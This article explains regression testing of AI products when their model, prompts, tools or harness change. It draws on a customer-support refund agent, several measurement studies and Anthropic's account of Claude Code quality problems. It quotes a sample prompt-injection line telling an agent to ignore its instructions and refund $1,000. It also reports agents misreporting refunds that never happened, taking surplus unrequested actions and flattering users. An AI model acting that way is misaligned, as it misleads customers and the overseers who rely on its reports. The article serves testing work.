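# Regression retesting of AI products after a component changes

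## What is retested when one part of an AI product changes?

Regression testing means rerunning tests after a software change to check whether what worked before still works. AI products need it as much as other software does, and probably more often. A product built on a language model also contains written instructions, ordinary code, links to other systems and filters against misuse. Its developer can replace any one of these *components* without changing the others. A *regression* is a decline, after a change, in behaviour that was previously acceptable. Regressions can affect quality (the product starts giving wrong answers) or safety (a filter stops catching fraud), and one change can cause both kinds.

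The usual advice is to test after every change. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) lists a changed prompt, an updated knowledge base, a new tool and a new model among the changes that call for testing. This advice doesn't specify what to test or what standard to test against.

### One refund request

An *agent*, such as one that handles customer support for an online shop, is a product in which a language model chooses the steps of a task and acts through other software. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists a model, tools and instructions as the core of any agent. An agent also has a loop that keeps calling the model until the task ends, and classifiers that screen for misuse.

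A customer writes that a kettle from order 4471 arrived cracked and asks for a $38 refund. The *harness*, the ordinary software around the model, receives the message first. It passes the message to a *safeguard classifier*, a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks or flags harmful ones. According to OpenAI's guide, such a classifier should stop, for example, a message telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions and refund $1,000 to the sender.

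The kettle message is harmless, so the harness builds the model's input. The input starts with the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation, which here include a rule that a human must approve refunds above $100. A description of the refund tool comes next, then the conversation so far. From this input, the *model* produces a structured request to run the refund tool with an order number and an amount. The harness reads the request and runs the *refund tool*, a small program that moves the money through the shop's payment system and returns a confirmation. The harness adds the confirmation to the conversation and calls the model again. The model then writes a reply to the customer, the classifier screens it, and the harness sends it.

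A *trace* is the recorded sequence of model outputs, tool calls and tool results in one run. Many products also have a *retrieval index*, a searchable store of documents from which the harness copies passages into the model's input.

### The vocabulary of ordinary software testing

Yoo and Harman (2010), in *Regression Testing Minimisation, Selection and Prioritisation*, a survey of the field before language models, describe regression testing as a comparison between two versions of a program. The version before the change, or its recorded results, is the *baseline*. The simplest method is to run every existing test on the new version, which testers call retest-all. Test suites grow as software grows, and eventually running every test becomes impractical. Testers then use *test selection*, choosing which tests to run after a given change. To choose well, they need *change-impact analysis*,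 which means working out which behaviours the change could affect.

Yoo and Harman describe an older scheme by Leung and White that sorts tests of ordinary code into three classes. Tests that run changed code must be rerun, tests that run only unchanged code don't need to be rerun yet, and other tests are obsolete, for instance because the specification has changed. If the shop raises its refund limit from $100 to $150, a test that expects the agent to refuse a $120 refund will fail, but this failure is not a regression.

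A component test checks one part alone, while an *end-to-end test* runs a task through the whole product and grades the final result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sketches an end-to-end test for a case almost identical to the kettle example. Code checks that the support ticket is closed and that a refund of no more than $100 went through. A *judge model*, a language model that grades another model's outputs, assesses whether the reply explained the resolution clearly and showed some empathy. Anthropic recommends that a regression suite contain tasks the agent already passes nearly every time, so that a falling score suggests that something has broken.

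### Where the classical assumptions fail

Leung and White's scheme depends on knowing which tests use the changed part. In the shop's agent, nearly all of the end-to-end tests use the model and the system prompt, so nearly the whole suite must be rerun after a switch to a new model or the rewording of one instruction. The developer also can't tell from the model's internals which behaviours a new sentence in the prompt will affect. Yoo and Harman noted that third-party components are hard to retest because their users cannot see inside them, and a language model rented from a vendor is an extreme case of this.

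Ordinary tests also assume that the same code gives the same result every time. A language model normally picks each next piece of text partly at random, so the kettle request may produce a different reply or tool call on the next run. Developers used to remove most of this randomness by setting the *temperature*, which controls it, to zero, but that option is disappearing. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists the setting as removed from the 21 October 2026 version of its programming interface. A test that passed yesterday may therefore fail today purely by chance, and developers need to run it repeatedly to distinguish chance from a real regression.

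The tester also has to decide what counts as correct, because the model can word its reply about the kettle in many acceptable ways. Comparing the text with the baseline would flag almost all of them. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes comparing the old and new versions for broken constraints instead, such as new factual errors, weaker refusals or more leakage of sensitive data. Traces also help. *Automated structural testing* gives the example of a user who asks for events in Munich in English, Chinese or German. The tester only needs to check that the agent called the right tool with the right city, rather than judge answers in three languages.

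Trace checks can be too strict. Anthropic warns against requiring a fixed order of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid routes the test's designers did not foresee. In the kettle example, it seems fair to check that the refund tool received order 4471 and $38, since every correct run must make that call, but probably not to check the sequence of lookups before it.

Even a clear failure can be caused by a faulty test. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark on which agents try to reproduce published research results. A researcher then found ambiguous tasks, tasks that no one could reproduce exactly, and a grader that rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…. The score rose to 95% after these problems were fixed and the model was run with a less restrictive harness. The same model also "failed" a flight-booking task by finding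 a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better. Anthropic counts this as a better solution, but a shop might count it as a failure if its agent found a similar loophole in its refund policy.

### Changes the developer did not make

In ordinary software, a developer usually knows when a component has changed. With a hosted model, this depends on which model name the developer uses, because the vendor can point some names to a different model. Google has aliases that switch automatically to each new stable model. OpenAI repointed its `chat-latest` name on 7 October and again on 24 November 2026, while recommending other models for production use. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, 2026) treats such unannounced updates as a supply-chain problem that the buyer of the model has to manage.

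The alternative is a *pinned snapshot*, a model version that the developer names explicitly so that it does not change unannounced. Pinning helps a good deal but does not freeze everything. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that the weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) stay fixed under a given name, but that the vendor's request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change and occasionally alter behaviour slightly. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI repaired an image-encoding bug that had degraded image understanding in two models, without changing their names, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. Although the repair was an improvement, image baselines recorded in the days before it no longer matched the current product.

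Pinning also lasts only until the provider retires the model, so the shop can delay the retest but not avoid it. OpenAI normally gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and Anthropic gives at least 60 days. On 23 November 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027.

### What one model update did to four prompts

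Ma, Yang and Kästner (2024), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, measured how model updates affect a very simple product, a prompt that asks a model to label a text "toxic" or "non-toxic". They tested five models from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, released between March 2022 and September 2023. The texts were 1,000 comments from the Civil Comments platform, of which 41 were toxic, and 174 discussions from the programming site GitHub, of which 74 were toxic. They wrote four prompts, set the temperature to zero and treated every pair of an older and a newer model as a possible update, which gave ten updates.

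One of these updates replaced the March 2023 snapshot of `gpt-3.5-turbo` with the June 2023 snapshot. Developers who called the model by its general name got the new snapshot without notice. Accuracy changed as follows.

| Prompt | Civil Comments | GitHub discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Short instruction, then the text | 76.7% → 67.1% | 81.0% → 82.2% |
| The text, then the short instruction | 74.3% → 74.5% | 79.9% → 86.2% |
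| Detailed definition of toxicity | 91.5% → 92.8% | 86.8% → 85.6% |
| Short instruction plus two examples | 73.3% → 77.4% | 81.6% → 77.6% |

The update hurt the short instruction badly on one set of texts and left it about level on the other, GitHub, where the 1.2-point difference came from two discussions. The prompt with examples gained on the first set and lost on the second. Whether the new model was better at detecting toxicity therefore depended on the prompt and the texts. A later update showed this more clearly. On Civil Comments, the detailed prompt had been the best of the four on each of the first four models, but on the fifth it fell from 92.8% to 73.3%, and the prompt with examples overtook it at 82.0%. A developer who retests only the old prompt on a new model may reject a model that needed a different prompt.

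Accuracy fell in 47 of 80 comparisons across all updates, prompts and datasets. This figure does not measure the risk of an ordinary upgrade, because only four of the ten pairs were consecutive releases.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure. On the Civil Comments sample, a program that labelled every comment "non-toxic" would score 95.9%, higher than any of the twenty combinations of model and prompt achieved. Because so few comments are toxic, the score mostly reflects false alarms. Single items are also a poor measure. About 11% of individual predictions went from right to wrong over an update, and these *negative flips* occurred in most of the updates that raised the overall score. In 64% of the flips, the model gave the same label every time when the researchers ran the text twenty times with some randomness switched on, so not all of them were borderline cases.

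### Slices

Ma and colleagues therefore propose a level in between. A *slice* is a group of related test items whose results are judged together, and a regression test fails when a slice's score drops by more than a set threshold. Their GitHub data show why this might work. Toxic discussions made up 42.5% of the set but 90% of the negative flips, so the updates mostly broke the detection of abuse. Among the toxic discussions, severe ones and those that attacked someone's code were over-represented. The evidence for these finer slices is weak because the code-related slice held only about 16 discussions.

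For the shop, slices might be refunds under the limit, refunds over it, requests in Spanish and attempted fraud. Suppose 20 of the suite's 1,000 items are fraud attempts, and the old version blocked them all. If the new version lets half of them through, the score on the fraud slice falls from 100% to 50%, but the overall score falls by only one percentage point, which a small gain on delivery questions would hide.

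Chishti later took up the idea, grouping tests by the risk they address, and reports that in exploratory trials on several model versions, targeted tests found regressions that overall metrics missed. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) adds the requirement that the product perform consistently within a slice, so that a few items can represent the rest. Smaller slices give noisier scores, though, and someone has to define the slices. Ma and colleagues could do so only because their GitHub data came with labels for the kind of toxicity, and methods for finding slices automatically are still a research topic.

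### Why passing parts do not make a working product

Testing only the component that changed takes less work, but it can miss failures in how the components work together. Suppose the shop moves to a new model. The old model wrote the amount in its refund request as `38.00`, and the new one writes `$38.00`. Anyone who grades the model alone will mark this correct, and so will most judge models. The refund tool also passes its own tests, because it pays out $38 when given the number 38.00. But the harness has to turn the model's text into a number before it can run the tool, and its conversion routine cannot read a dollar sign, so the customer gets no money.

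What the customer sees depends on how the harness handles the error. If the harness returns an error message to the model, the model may well correct the format on a second attempt, leaving only a slower reply and a slightly higher bill as traces of the fault. If the harness discards the error, the model may write a friendly message about a refund that never happened. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent, which can end a conversation by announcing a booking but should be graded on whether the reservation exists in the database. An end-to-end test for the shop should likewise check the payment system for the refund. It should also use the same harness as the live product, because a cleaner test harness might accept the dollar sign.

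Component tests are still useful because an end-to-end failure does not by itself locate the fault. In this example, the trace would locate it by showing a correct amount in the model's output and no refund after it. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* recommends testing both the changed component and its interactions with the rest of the system. This example lacked a small test that feeds the new model's actual output into the old harness and checks whether a number comes out.

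## What breaks when the model version is replaced?

The stray dollar sign in the refund request came from one change in behavior. A new model version changes many behaviors at once, often for the better. Even when the overall score goes up, the shop needs to find the tasks that got worse.

The *negative flip rate* is the share of all test items that are negative flips, meaning the old version got them right and the new one gets them wrong. Suppose the shop has 100 test items and the old model passes 80 of them. The new model passes 12 of the 20 that the old one failed, but it fails 7 of the 80 that the old one passed. The score rises five points to 85 (80 + 12 − 7), and the negative flip rate is 7%. That rate can't be worked out from the score alone, because five gains with no losses would also give 85, and so would 20 gains with 15 losses.

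Counting flips from a single run of each item is unreliable, though, because an item that passes half the time under both versions will go from pass to fail in a quarter of comparisons.

### Fifty runs of 900 items

In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) compared three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, by running 900 items 50 times on each model. They ran the tests between 30 July and 13 August 2026, and changed only the model name in each request. The items came from three public benchmarks: 500 graduate-level knowledge questions from SuperGPQA, 100 olympiad problems from Omni-MATH hard, and all 300 prompts of IFBench, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions about its answer. They compared the models across each single-step upgrade and across the direct jump from GPT-5.4 to Sol.

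Xu and Wu counted an item as reliably better or worse only if it met two conditions. First, the difference between its two pass counts had to be significant under Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a difference at least that large if the true pass rates were equal. Because hundreds of such tests will produce some false alarms, they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items to 5%. Second, the pass rate had to change by at least 20 percentage points, for example from 45 passes in 50 to 35. They called any other item practically equivalent if the 95% confidence interval for the difference lay entirely within 20 points of zero, and inconclusive if it did not.

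They then tested whether chance could explain the changes. For each item, they pooled the 100 results from the two models, split them at random into two groups of 50, and classified the item again. Across 1,000 such reshuffles, the 95th percentile of the share of "changed" items was zero for every benchmark and every upgrade, so chance explains practically none of the changes below.

| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in score (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
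|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 → Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 → Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

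The score rose in six of the nine comparisons, but 4.4% to 8.3% of the items got reliably worse in each of those six. A developer who accepted any upgrade with a higher score would have accepted all of these regressions. On the mathematics problems, 6% of items got worse in the first step and 15% in the second, but only 5% got worse in the direct jump from GPT-5.4 to Sol, because some changes cancelled out. Developers who skip a version should therefore compare the new version directly with the one they are replacing, rather than add up the results of each step.

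A single run per item would have missed more than half of the 202 reliable regressions. Xu and Wu picked one of the 50 runs at random for each item and model, which gave 175 flips from right to wrong across the nine comparisons. Only 87 of these were reliable regressions, and the other 88 were either noise or too uncertain to call.

These percentages are probably too high for an ordinary regression suite. Xu and Wu chose benchmarks with many items that the models sometimes pass and sometimes fail, and they rejected popular ones such as MMLU-Pro because the models' results on most items were too uniform. A suite of tasks that the old model passes nearly every time will contain fewer of these borderline items. Some researchers try to predict which items will flip before running them. Others work on the models themselves, and Xu and Wu credit Echterhoff and colleagues with a 2024 training method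 that aims to reduce negative flips in a new version.

### A regression in format alone

Sol followed IFBench's instructions about as often as GPT-5.5 did, but it scored lower because it more often added formatting that violated their exact wording. The benchmark's official grading program can score each response in two ways. Strict scoring checks the response exactly as the model wrote it, while loose scoring first cleans up a fixed set of surface-format differences. Between GPT-5.5 and Sol, the average fell 3.9 points under strict scoring, from 64.6% to 60.7%, but only 0.04 points under loose scoring.

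Someone reading the answer on a screen might not notice or care, but a harness that has to parse it will fail, as the shop's did on `$38.00`. Which score matters depends on what receives the output. For a product like the shop's agent, the most faithful grader is probably the harness's own parsing code. The loose score is still worth computing. If only the strict score has fallen, a more tolerant parser or a firmer instruction about format may fix most of the failures, whereas a fall in both suggests that the model has become worse at the task.

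A product can also get slower or more expensive with no change in its answers. On IFBench, the average request to Sol used 1,847 tokens (the pieces of text by which vendors bill), 36% more than the 1,357 for GPT-5.5. The previous upgrade had nearly halved token use on mathematics.

### Tests on whole workflows

Each item in Xu and Wu's study was a single question with a single answer. The models had no tools, no customer records and no company policy to apply, so the study couldn't show whether a new model would, for example, refund the same purchase twice.

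*GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting*, published in July 2026 by Toloka, a company that sells AI data and evaluations, covers this kind of failure. Toloka tested GPT-5.5 and two GPT-5.6 models, Sol and the cheaper Terra, on 711 simulated business tasks in six domains, including airlines, travel and logistics. The agent had to look up records, read the policy and make the right changes with its tools. A run passed only if the database ended in exactly the state an expert had specified. Toloka ran every task five times per configuration, with the same prompts, tools and grading for all models.

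At medium reasoning effort, a setting for how long the model works on a problem before it answers, GPT-5.5 passed 65.7% of runs, Sol 62.0% and Terra 57.0%. At a higher setting, the pass rates were 66.2%, 62.2% and 59.5%. All four declines from GPT-5.5 were statistically significant. By contrast, Toloka found gains on the same tasks for all eleven other within-family upgrades it had measured, including a three-point gain from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5.

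Yet Sol beat GPT-5.5 in seven of eight comparisons on public agent benchmarks. Toloka attributes this to public rankings being too coarse to show a decline of this size. When it compared its own scores for 17 other models with a public index, the two ranked the models similarly, but individual models typically fell about nine points from the line relating the two sets of scores. A four-point decline would be too small to notice amid that variation, so a developer can detect it only by running both versions on the same tasks and comparing the results task by task.

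Toloka then examined every task on which the result had clearly reversed, with at least four passes in five under one model and at most one in five under the other. There were 123 such regressions and 30 such improvements across the four comparisons, with some tasks counted more than once. A language model reviewed each case twice, which is why the counts are ranges:

| What went wrong | Regressions (of 123) |
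|---|---|
| Surplus action, such as a duplicate ticket or further changes after the correct one | 39–43 |
| Wrong value written to the right record | 30–31 |
| Relevant rule found but misapplied | 23–28 |
| Required step left out | 16–17 |
| Ambiguous task, defensible answer | 4 |
| Failure to find the information | 3–4 |

Extra actions and wrong values together make up 56% to 60% of the cases, slightly less than the two-thirds in Toloka's summary. In one travel cancellation, policy made a $35 fee non-refundable. The newer model calculated the correct refund of $662 but paid out $697. A judge model given only the reasoning would have passed this case. In an airline case, the agent updated the customer's contact details correctly, then opened an extra ticket that required no action.

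Some intermediate measurements improved while the results got worse. The share of runs with a tool error fell from 21% to between 7% and 10%, almost entirely because the new models stopped sending badly formed calls in the airline tasks. A developer watching only tool errors would have concluded that the upgrade was going well. But exact duplicate calls rose from 19% to between 24% and 30%. Extra reasoning did not reliably help either. Moving to the higher reasoning setting raised Terra's score by 2.5 points but barely changed Sol's.

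The main weakness of this comparison is that Toloka tested GPT-5.5 in April and May and GPT-5.6 in July, and it acknowledges that it can't rule out an unseen change on OpenAI's servers in between. Its exact grading also counts a harmless extra ticket as a failure, although the scores still fell under several more lenient measures. Toloka held the prompts constant, so it measured what happens when a developer swaps the model and changes nothing else. OpenAI's *Builders guide to GPT-5.6* reports better results from the same kind of swap. With an unchanged harness, Sol at low effort beat GPT-5.5 at high effort on a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, and the guide quotes a startup that got its best results the same way. The two accounts are compatible, since a benchmark that rewards reaching a solution may not penalise an agent for continuing to act afterwards. Toloka's tasks are more relevant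 to a shop whose agent moves money.

### How a prompt becomes fitted to one model

Developers usually write a system prompt by testing a draft, adding a sentence when they find a failure, and testing again. They keep whatever works on the current model, so the finished prompt corrects that model's weaknesses. It also leaves out instructions for whatever the model already did correctly, and these omissions are harder to notice because nothing in the prompt records them.

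Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) describe in *Prompt Migration* how this affected their company, Tursio, which makes a search product for business databases. The product turns a user's plain-English question into database operations such as filters and sorts, using 33 model calls per question on average. Small declines add up over that many calls. If each call went wrong once in a thousand times and any error spoiled the answer, about 3% of questions would fail.

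Tursio built its product on GPT-4-32k in 2023. In June 2024 OpenAI announced that it would shut that model down a year later, so Tursio moved to GPT-4.5-preview. In April 2025 OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would shut down that model as well, and Tursio moved to GPT-4.1. With the old prompts, the regression suite's pass rate was 100% on GPT-4-32k, 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview and 98% on GPT-4.1. The perfect score on GPT-4-32k is expected, since Tursio had developed the prompts on that model.

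Many failures involved requirements the prompts had never stated. For a question about a trend "over time", GPT-4.1 didn't sort the results by date, which the old model had done without being told. Both newer models invented column names. GPT-4.5-preview also returned output in the wrong format and added remarks such as "could not find", which Tursio's parser couldn't read. The old prompt for extracting filters was, in simplified form, a few short sentences and some examples. Its replacement specifies the exact output format and what to return when there are no filters, and it instructs the model to infer columns that the question only implies. Some prompts grew from a few lines to a page. With the new prompts, GPT-4.1 passed the whole suite.

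Tursio also put together a separate set of 110 questions, drawn from hundreds of customer workloads and sorted into three levels of difficulty. The hard ones include questions with unstated filters or sorting, which had caused trouble in earlier migrations. Its procedure for the next model is as follows:

1. Run the 110 questions on the new model and note which tasks fail.
2. Rewrite the prompts behind those tasks.
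3. Use the vendor's prompting guide as the reference for the rewriting.
4. Run the questions again, and keep rewriting until all of them pass.
5. Run the ordinary regression suite. If anything fails there, add to the 110 questions and start again.

The first migration took a couple of months, and Tripathi and colleagues report that this procedure cuts the work to a couple of weeks. That matters because a vendor such as Anthropic may give only 60 days' notice. A developer who waits until the old model is gone also can't run both versions side by side. The fourth step is a weakness, because rewriting the prompts until every question passes fits them to those questions. A full score then shows that Tursio has fixed the known failures, but it is weaker evidence about questions Tursio hasn't collected. Keeping some questions out of the rewriting would give a fairer test.

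The right fix also differs between models. Tursio had to make its prompts longer and more explicit for GPT-4.1, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends shorter prompts and warns that old step-by-step instructions can make answers mechanical.

### How well prompts carry over

*PromptBridge* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures this problem with the *transfer gap*, which is the new model's score with the old model's best prompt minus its score with its own best prompt. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-4o scored 91.10%. OpenAI's stronger o3 scored 92.27% with the same prompt and 98.37% with a prompt tuned for it, so the transfer gap was −6.1 points even though the upgrade raised the score. A regression test would have missed this gap because it compares the new version with the old one, not with what the new one could achieve.

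How much a score drops when a prompt is reused on another model can depend on the direction of the switch. A prompt tuned for GPT-5 scored 68.70% on the smaller Llama-3.1-70B, compared with 79.47% for Llama's own best prompt. Using Llama's prompt on GPT-5 lowered GPT-5's score by only 2.4 points.

The paper's method, PromptBridge, is designed to close the gap automatically. It first searches for a good prompt for each model on a few practice tasks, by repeatedly running a prompt, scoring the answers and having a language model propose a better version. GPT-5 then summarises how the best prompts for the two models differ, and uses this summary to rewrite prompts for tasks outside the practice set. On five programming benchmarks, the rewritten prompts beat the unchanged ones for all three target models. For example, o3's score on HumanEval rose from 92.27% to 97.15%.

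Results were less consistent in a system of four cooperating agents. When Wang and colleagues moved only the planning agent from GPT-4o to Llama, the system scored 92.07% with the old prompt and 87.20% with the rewritten one. Other automatic tools sometimes did far worse. A prompt produced by one of them, MIPROv2, lowered o4-mini's score on a set of basic programming tasks from 79.09% to 15.95%. An automatically rewritten prompt therefore needs the same retest as one written by hand.

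Other studies disagree about how well prompts carry over to a new model. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested prompts optimised for each of eleven models on the other ten. The transferred prompts lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4 points relative to the receiving model's baseline, and most transfers were neutral or harmful. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites earlier work in which the best prompt templates didn't carry over even within one model family. By contrast, *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026) found that prompts optimised on one small model kept much of their benefit on most combinations of task and new model. Verint, a maker of customer-service software, also found that its old prompt carried over well.

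Part of the disagreement may come from mixing different kinds of instruction. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* (Venkataraman, Nikolakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) separated them in a study where models extracted attributes such as screen size from 128,000 product records at Amazon. Descriptions of the task carried over reliably, but instructions about output structure and vendor-specific formatting did not. The paper's tool rewrites only the parts that don't carry over, and it roughly matched human experts with 97% less manual work. The accuracy gains were modest, however. On Amazon's Nova Lite model, a combined measure of precision and recall rose from 75.1% with a standard prompt to 76.5% with the automatic rewrite and 76.6% with the experts' version. For the shop, this suggests leaving the refund rules alone at first and looking hardest at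 the instructions about format. However, an instruction that was never in the prompt can't carry over, as with Tursio's missing date sorts.

### Rejected settings and changed habits

Some breakages can be detected without statistics because the request simply returns an error. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists four changes that can break code written for Claude Opus 5. For example, the new model returns an error if a developer tries to turn off its reasoning or force it to call a tool. Similarly, developers can set the reasoning effort of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to "none", but according to OpenAI's *Model guidance*, GPT-6 Astra does not support that setting.

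The error is easy to find, but fixing it may create a new risk. Suppose the shop's harness forces the agent to look up the order before every reply. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic recommends replacing the forced call with an instruction in the prompt about when the tool applies. The lookup is then no longer guaranteed, so the shop needs a new test that counts how often the model follows the instruction.

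Other changes produce no error. By default, the short notes that Opus 5.5 writes between tool calls are no longer returned as ordinary text, so a product that shows them to customers as progress updates stops showing those updates. A request that doesn't specify an effort level now runs at medium, rather than high as in Opus 5. The new model also runs behind an additional safeguard classifier for biology. A declined request returns the normal HTTP success code, with a separate field marking the refusal, so a monitoring system that counts only error codes would record the request as successful.

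Going back to the old model can also lose stored reasoning. Opus 5.5 can read the reasoning in a conversation that began on Opus 5, but Opus 5 can't read reasoning from Opus 5.5. If the shop reverses the upgrade while customers are in mid-conversation, Anthropic's interface drops that reasoning, but the request still succeeds. The shop should therefore test the switch in both directions with conversations already under way.

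Response length, tone and initiative also change between versions. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5*, the model works well with prompts written for its predecessor, but its verbosity, running commentary and scope of work are among the behaviours that most often need adjusting. It also delegates to helper agents more readily, which multiplies cost and time on small tasks. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI advises that customer-facing products may need explicit instructions about warmth and personality. Tone can become a safety matter, as it did in 2025 when an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Generated code needs checking too, since *ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o did up to 50% worse than the older GPT-3.5-turbo at including the imports its code needed.

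The length of answers can also affect safety. In the system card for Opus 5, which describes its safety tests, Anthropic reports that the model's answers are sometimes longer and more detailed than is desirable in conversations about reducing harm. Anthropic also reports that the model handles harmful requests better on the company's own chat service, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the programming interface with no system prompt. Developers who build on the interface can't assume they will get the chat service's results, so they need to rerun harmful requests with their own system prompt.

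## What breaks when a prompt, a tool or the surrounding software changes?

A product can get worse while its model stays the same. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained for weeks that its work had deteriorated. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software and instructions around the model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that none of them changed the model weights. Developers who used the same models through the API were unaffected.

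### Three changes to Claude Code

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes worked for so long that the screen appeared frozen. Internal evaluations had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits on most tasks, and Anthropic had judged the decline acceptable. Users disagreed, so Anthropic made the setting easier to find. Most people still kept the default, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

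The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. A harness normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation history so that the model can later see why it made an edit. Anthropic caches recently processed input, which makes the next request cheaper, and discards it after a period of inactivity. A user who returned after an hour would have to pay to reprocess the whole conversation, so Anthropic decided to shorten the conversation by clearing the old reasoning once. Instead, the harness cleared it on every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the most recent block. The model had less and less record of the reasons for its actions, and users saw repetition and odd tool choices. The repeated clearing also stopped requests from using the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits early.

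This code had passed human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, which tests that start every task afresh never reach. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce. One ran only on internal servers, and the other, a change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and released a fix on 10 April. The shop could test for a similar fault by simulating an hour's gap, continuing for several turns, and checking that the harness still sends the reasoning it is supposed to keep. This test would not require judging any of the model's answers.

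The third change was a length limit in the system prompt. Anthropic added it on 16 April together with a new model, Opus 4.7, which was wordier than its predecessor. The limit was 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in the final response, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the limit on 20 April.

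### Testing a prompt line by line

Anthropic found the damage by *ablation*, which means removing a part to measure what it contributes. The tester runs the suite with the full prompt, then reruns it with one line deleted and everything else unchanged. Then the tester restores that line and deletes the next. If the score rises when a line is removed, that line was probably lowering it.

Ablation measures the effect of each line with all the others present. This matters because Anthropic says the length limit hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes, so a test of the new line in an older prompt might have shown no effect. But ablation can miss effects too. If the shop's prompt contains "be brief" in one place and "answer in two sentences" in another, deleting either line may change very little because the other still has the same effect. The tester would have to delete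 both to measure that effect.

The broader suite probably mattered as much as the method, since the same line had passed a narrower suite for weeks. Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation that showed the drop or say how many tasks it contained. Testing many lines on many evaluations will also produce some declines by chance, and confirming a 3% drop takes a large sample. The drop appeared on two models, which makes a fluke less likely.

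Prompt edits can also improve one measure while worsening another. In *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026), developers of a digital-avatar agent kept the model fixed and edited its prompts, skills and tools. The first round raised accuracy from 82.40 to 92.13 but reduced a second measure, effectiveness, to 84.16. A second round brought both above 92. Adding more rules for rare cases then lowered one or both, so the developers stopped at the second version.

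Anthropic now runs a broad evaluation suite on each model separately for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and continues the ablations. It also restricts instructions meant for one model to that model. Without that restriction, the length limit Anthropic wrote while preparing for Opus 4.7 also lowered the score of Opus 4.6. Changes that might trade intelligence for something else get a waiting period, more evaluations and a gradual rollout. More Anthropic staff will use the exact public build, and the company's automated code reviewer will receive more of the related code. When Anthropic reran the reviewer on the caching change with that extra code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

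### Why the three faults looked like one

The release dates give the following timeline.

| Dates in 2026 | Lower default effort | Repeated loss of reasoning | Length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Yes | No | No |
| 26 March–6 April | Yes | Yes | No |
| 7–9 April | No | Yes | No |
| 10–15 April | No | No | No |
| 16–19 April | No | No | Yes |

Only two of the changes were active at the same time, and they did not affect all the same users. A user who had manually chosen high effort would not have noticed the new default, and a user who never left a session idle would not have encountered the caching bug. Someone affected by both would still have had a forgetful agent on 8 April, after Anthropic had restored the effort level, and might have concluded that the effort level was never the problem. Complaints from 17 April would have seemed to describe the same fault, although the cause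 was new.

A bug confined to a few sessions barely changes averages over all users, just as a failing slice barely changes an overall score. Anthropic says it could not at first distinguish the early reports from normal variation in feedback, and that neither its evaluations nor its internal use reproduced the problems.

According to InfoQ, Stella Laurenzo audited 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude Code had shifted from researching first towards editing first. An audit of users' own records can show that behaviour changed, but it can't easily identify which change was responsible. To make that possible, a developer can put every change behind its own switch, record in each trace which switches were on, and rerun the same tasks with one switch changed at a time.

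### Four changes make sixteen products

Testing one change at a time leaves combinations of changes untested. Suppose the shop has a new version of its model, its system prompt, its refund tool and its harness. Each can be old or new, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible products. If the shop tests the baseline and then each new component alone, it covers five of them. The other eleven contain two, three or four new components. They include the product the shop intends to release, in which all four are new. Some of the others will reach customers if the shop releases the components on different days or has to withdraw one of them.

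Two changes that are harmless separately can cause an error together. Suppose a new refund tool confirms the amount in cents, as `3800`, where the old one returned `38.00`, and a new prompt asks the agent to state the refunded amount in its reply, which the old prompt did not. With only the new tool, the customer never sees the number, and with only the new prompt, the customer reads "$38". With both, the agent may well tell the customer that the refund is $3,800.

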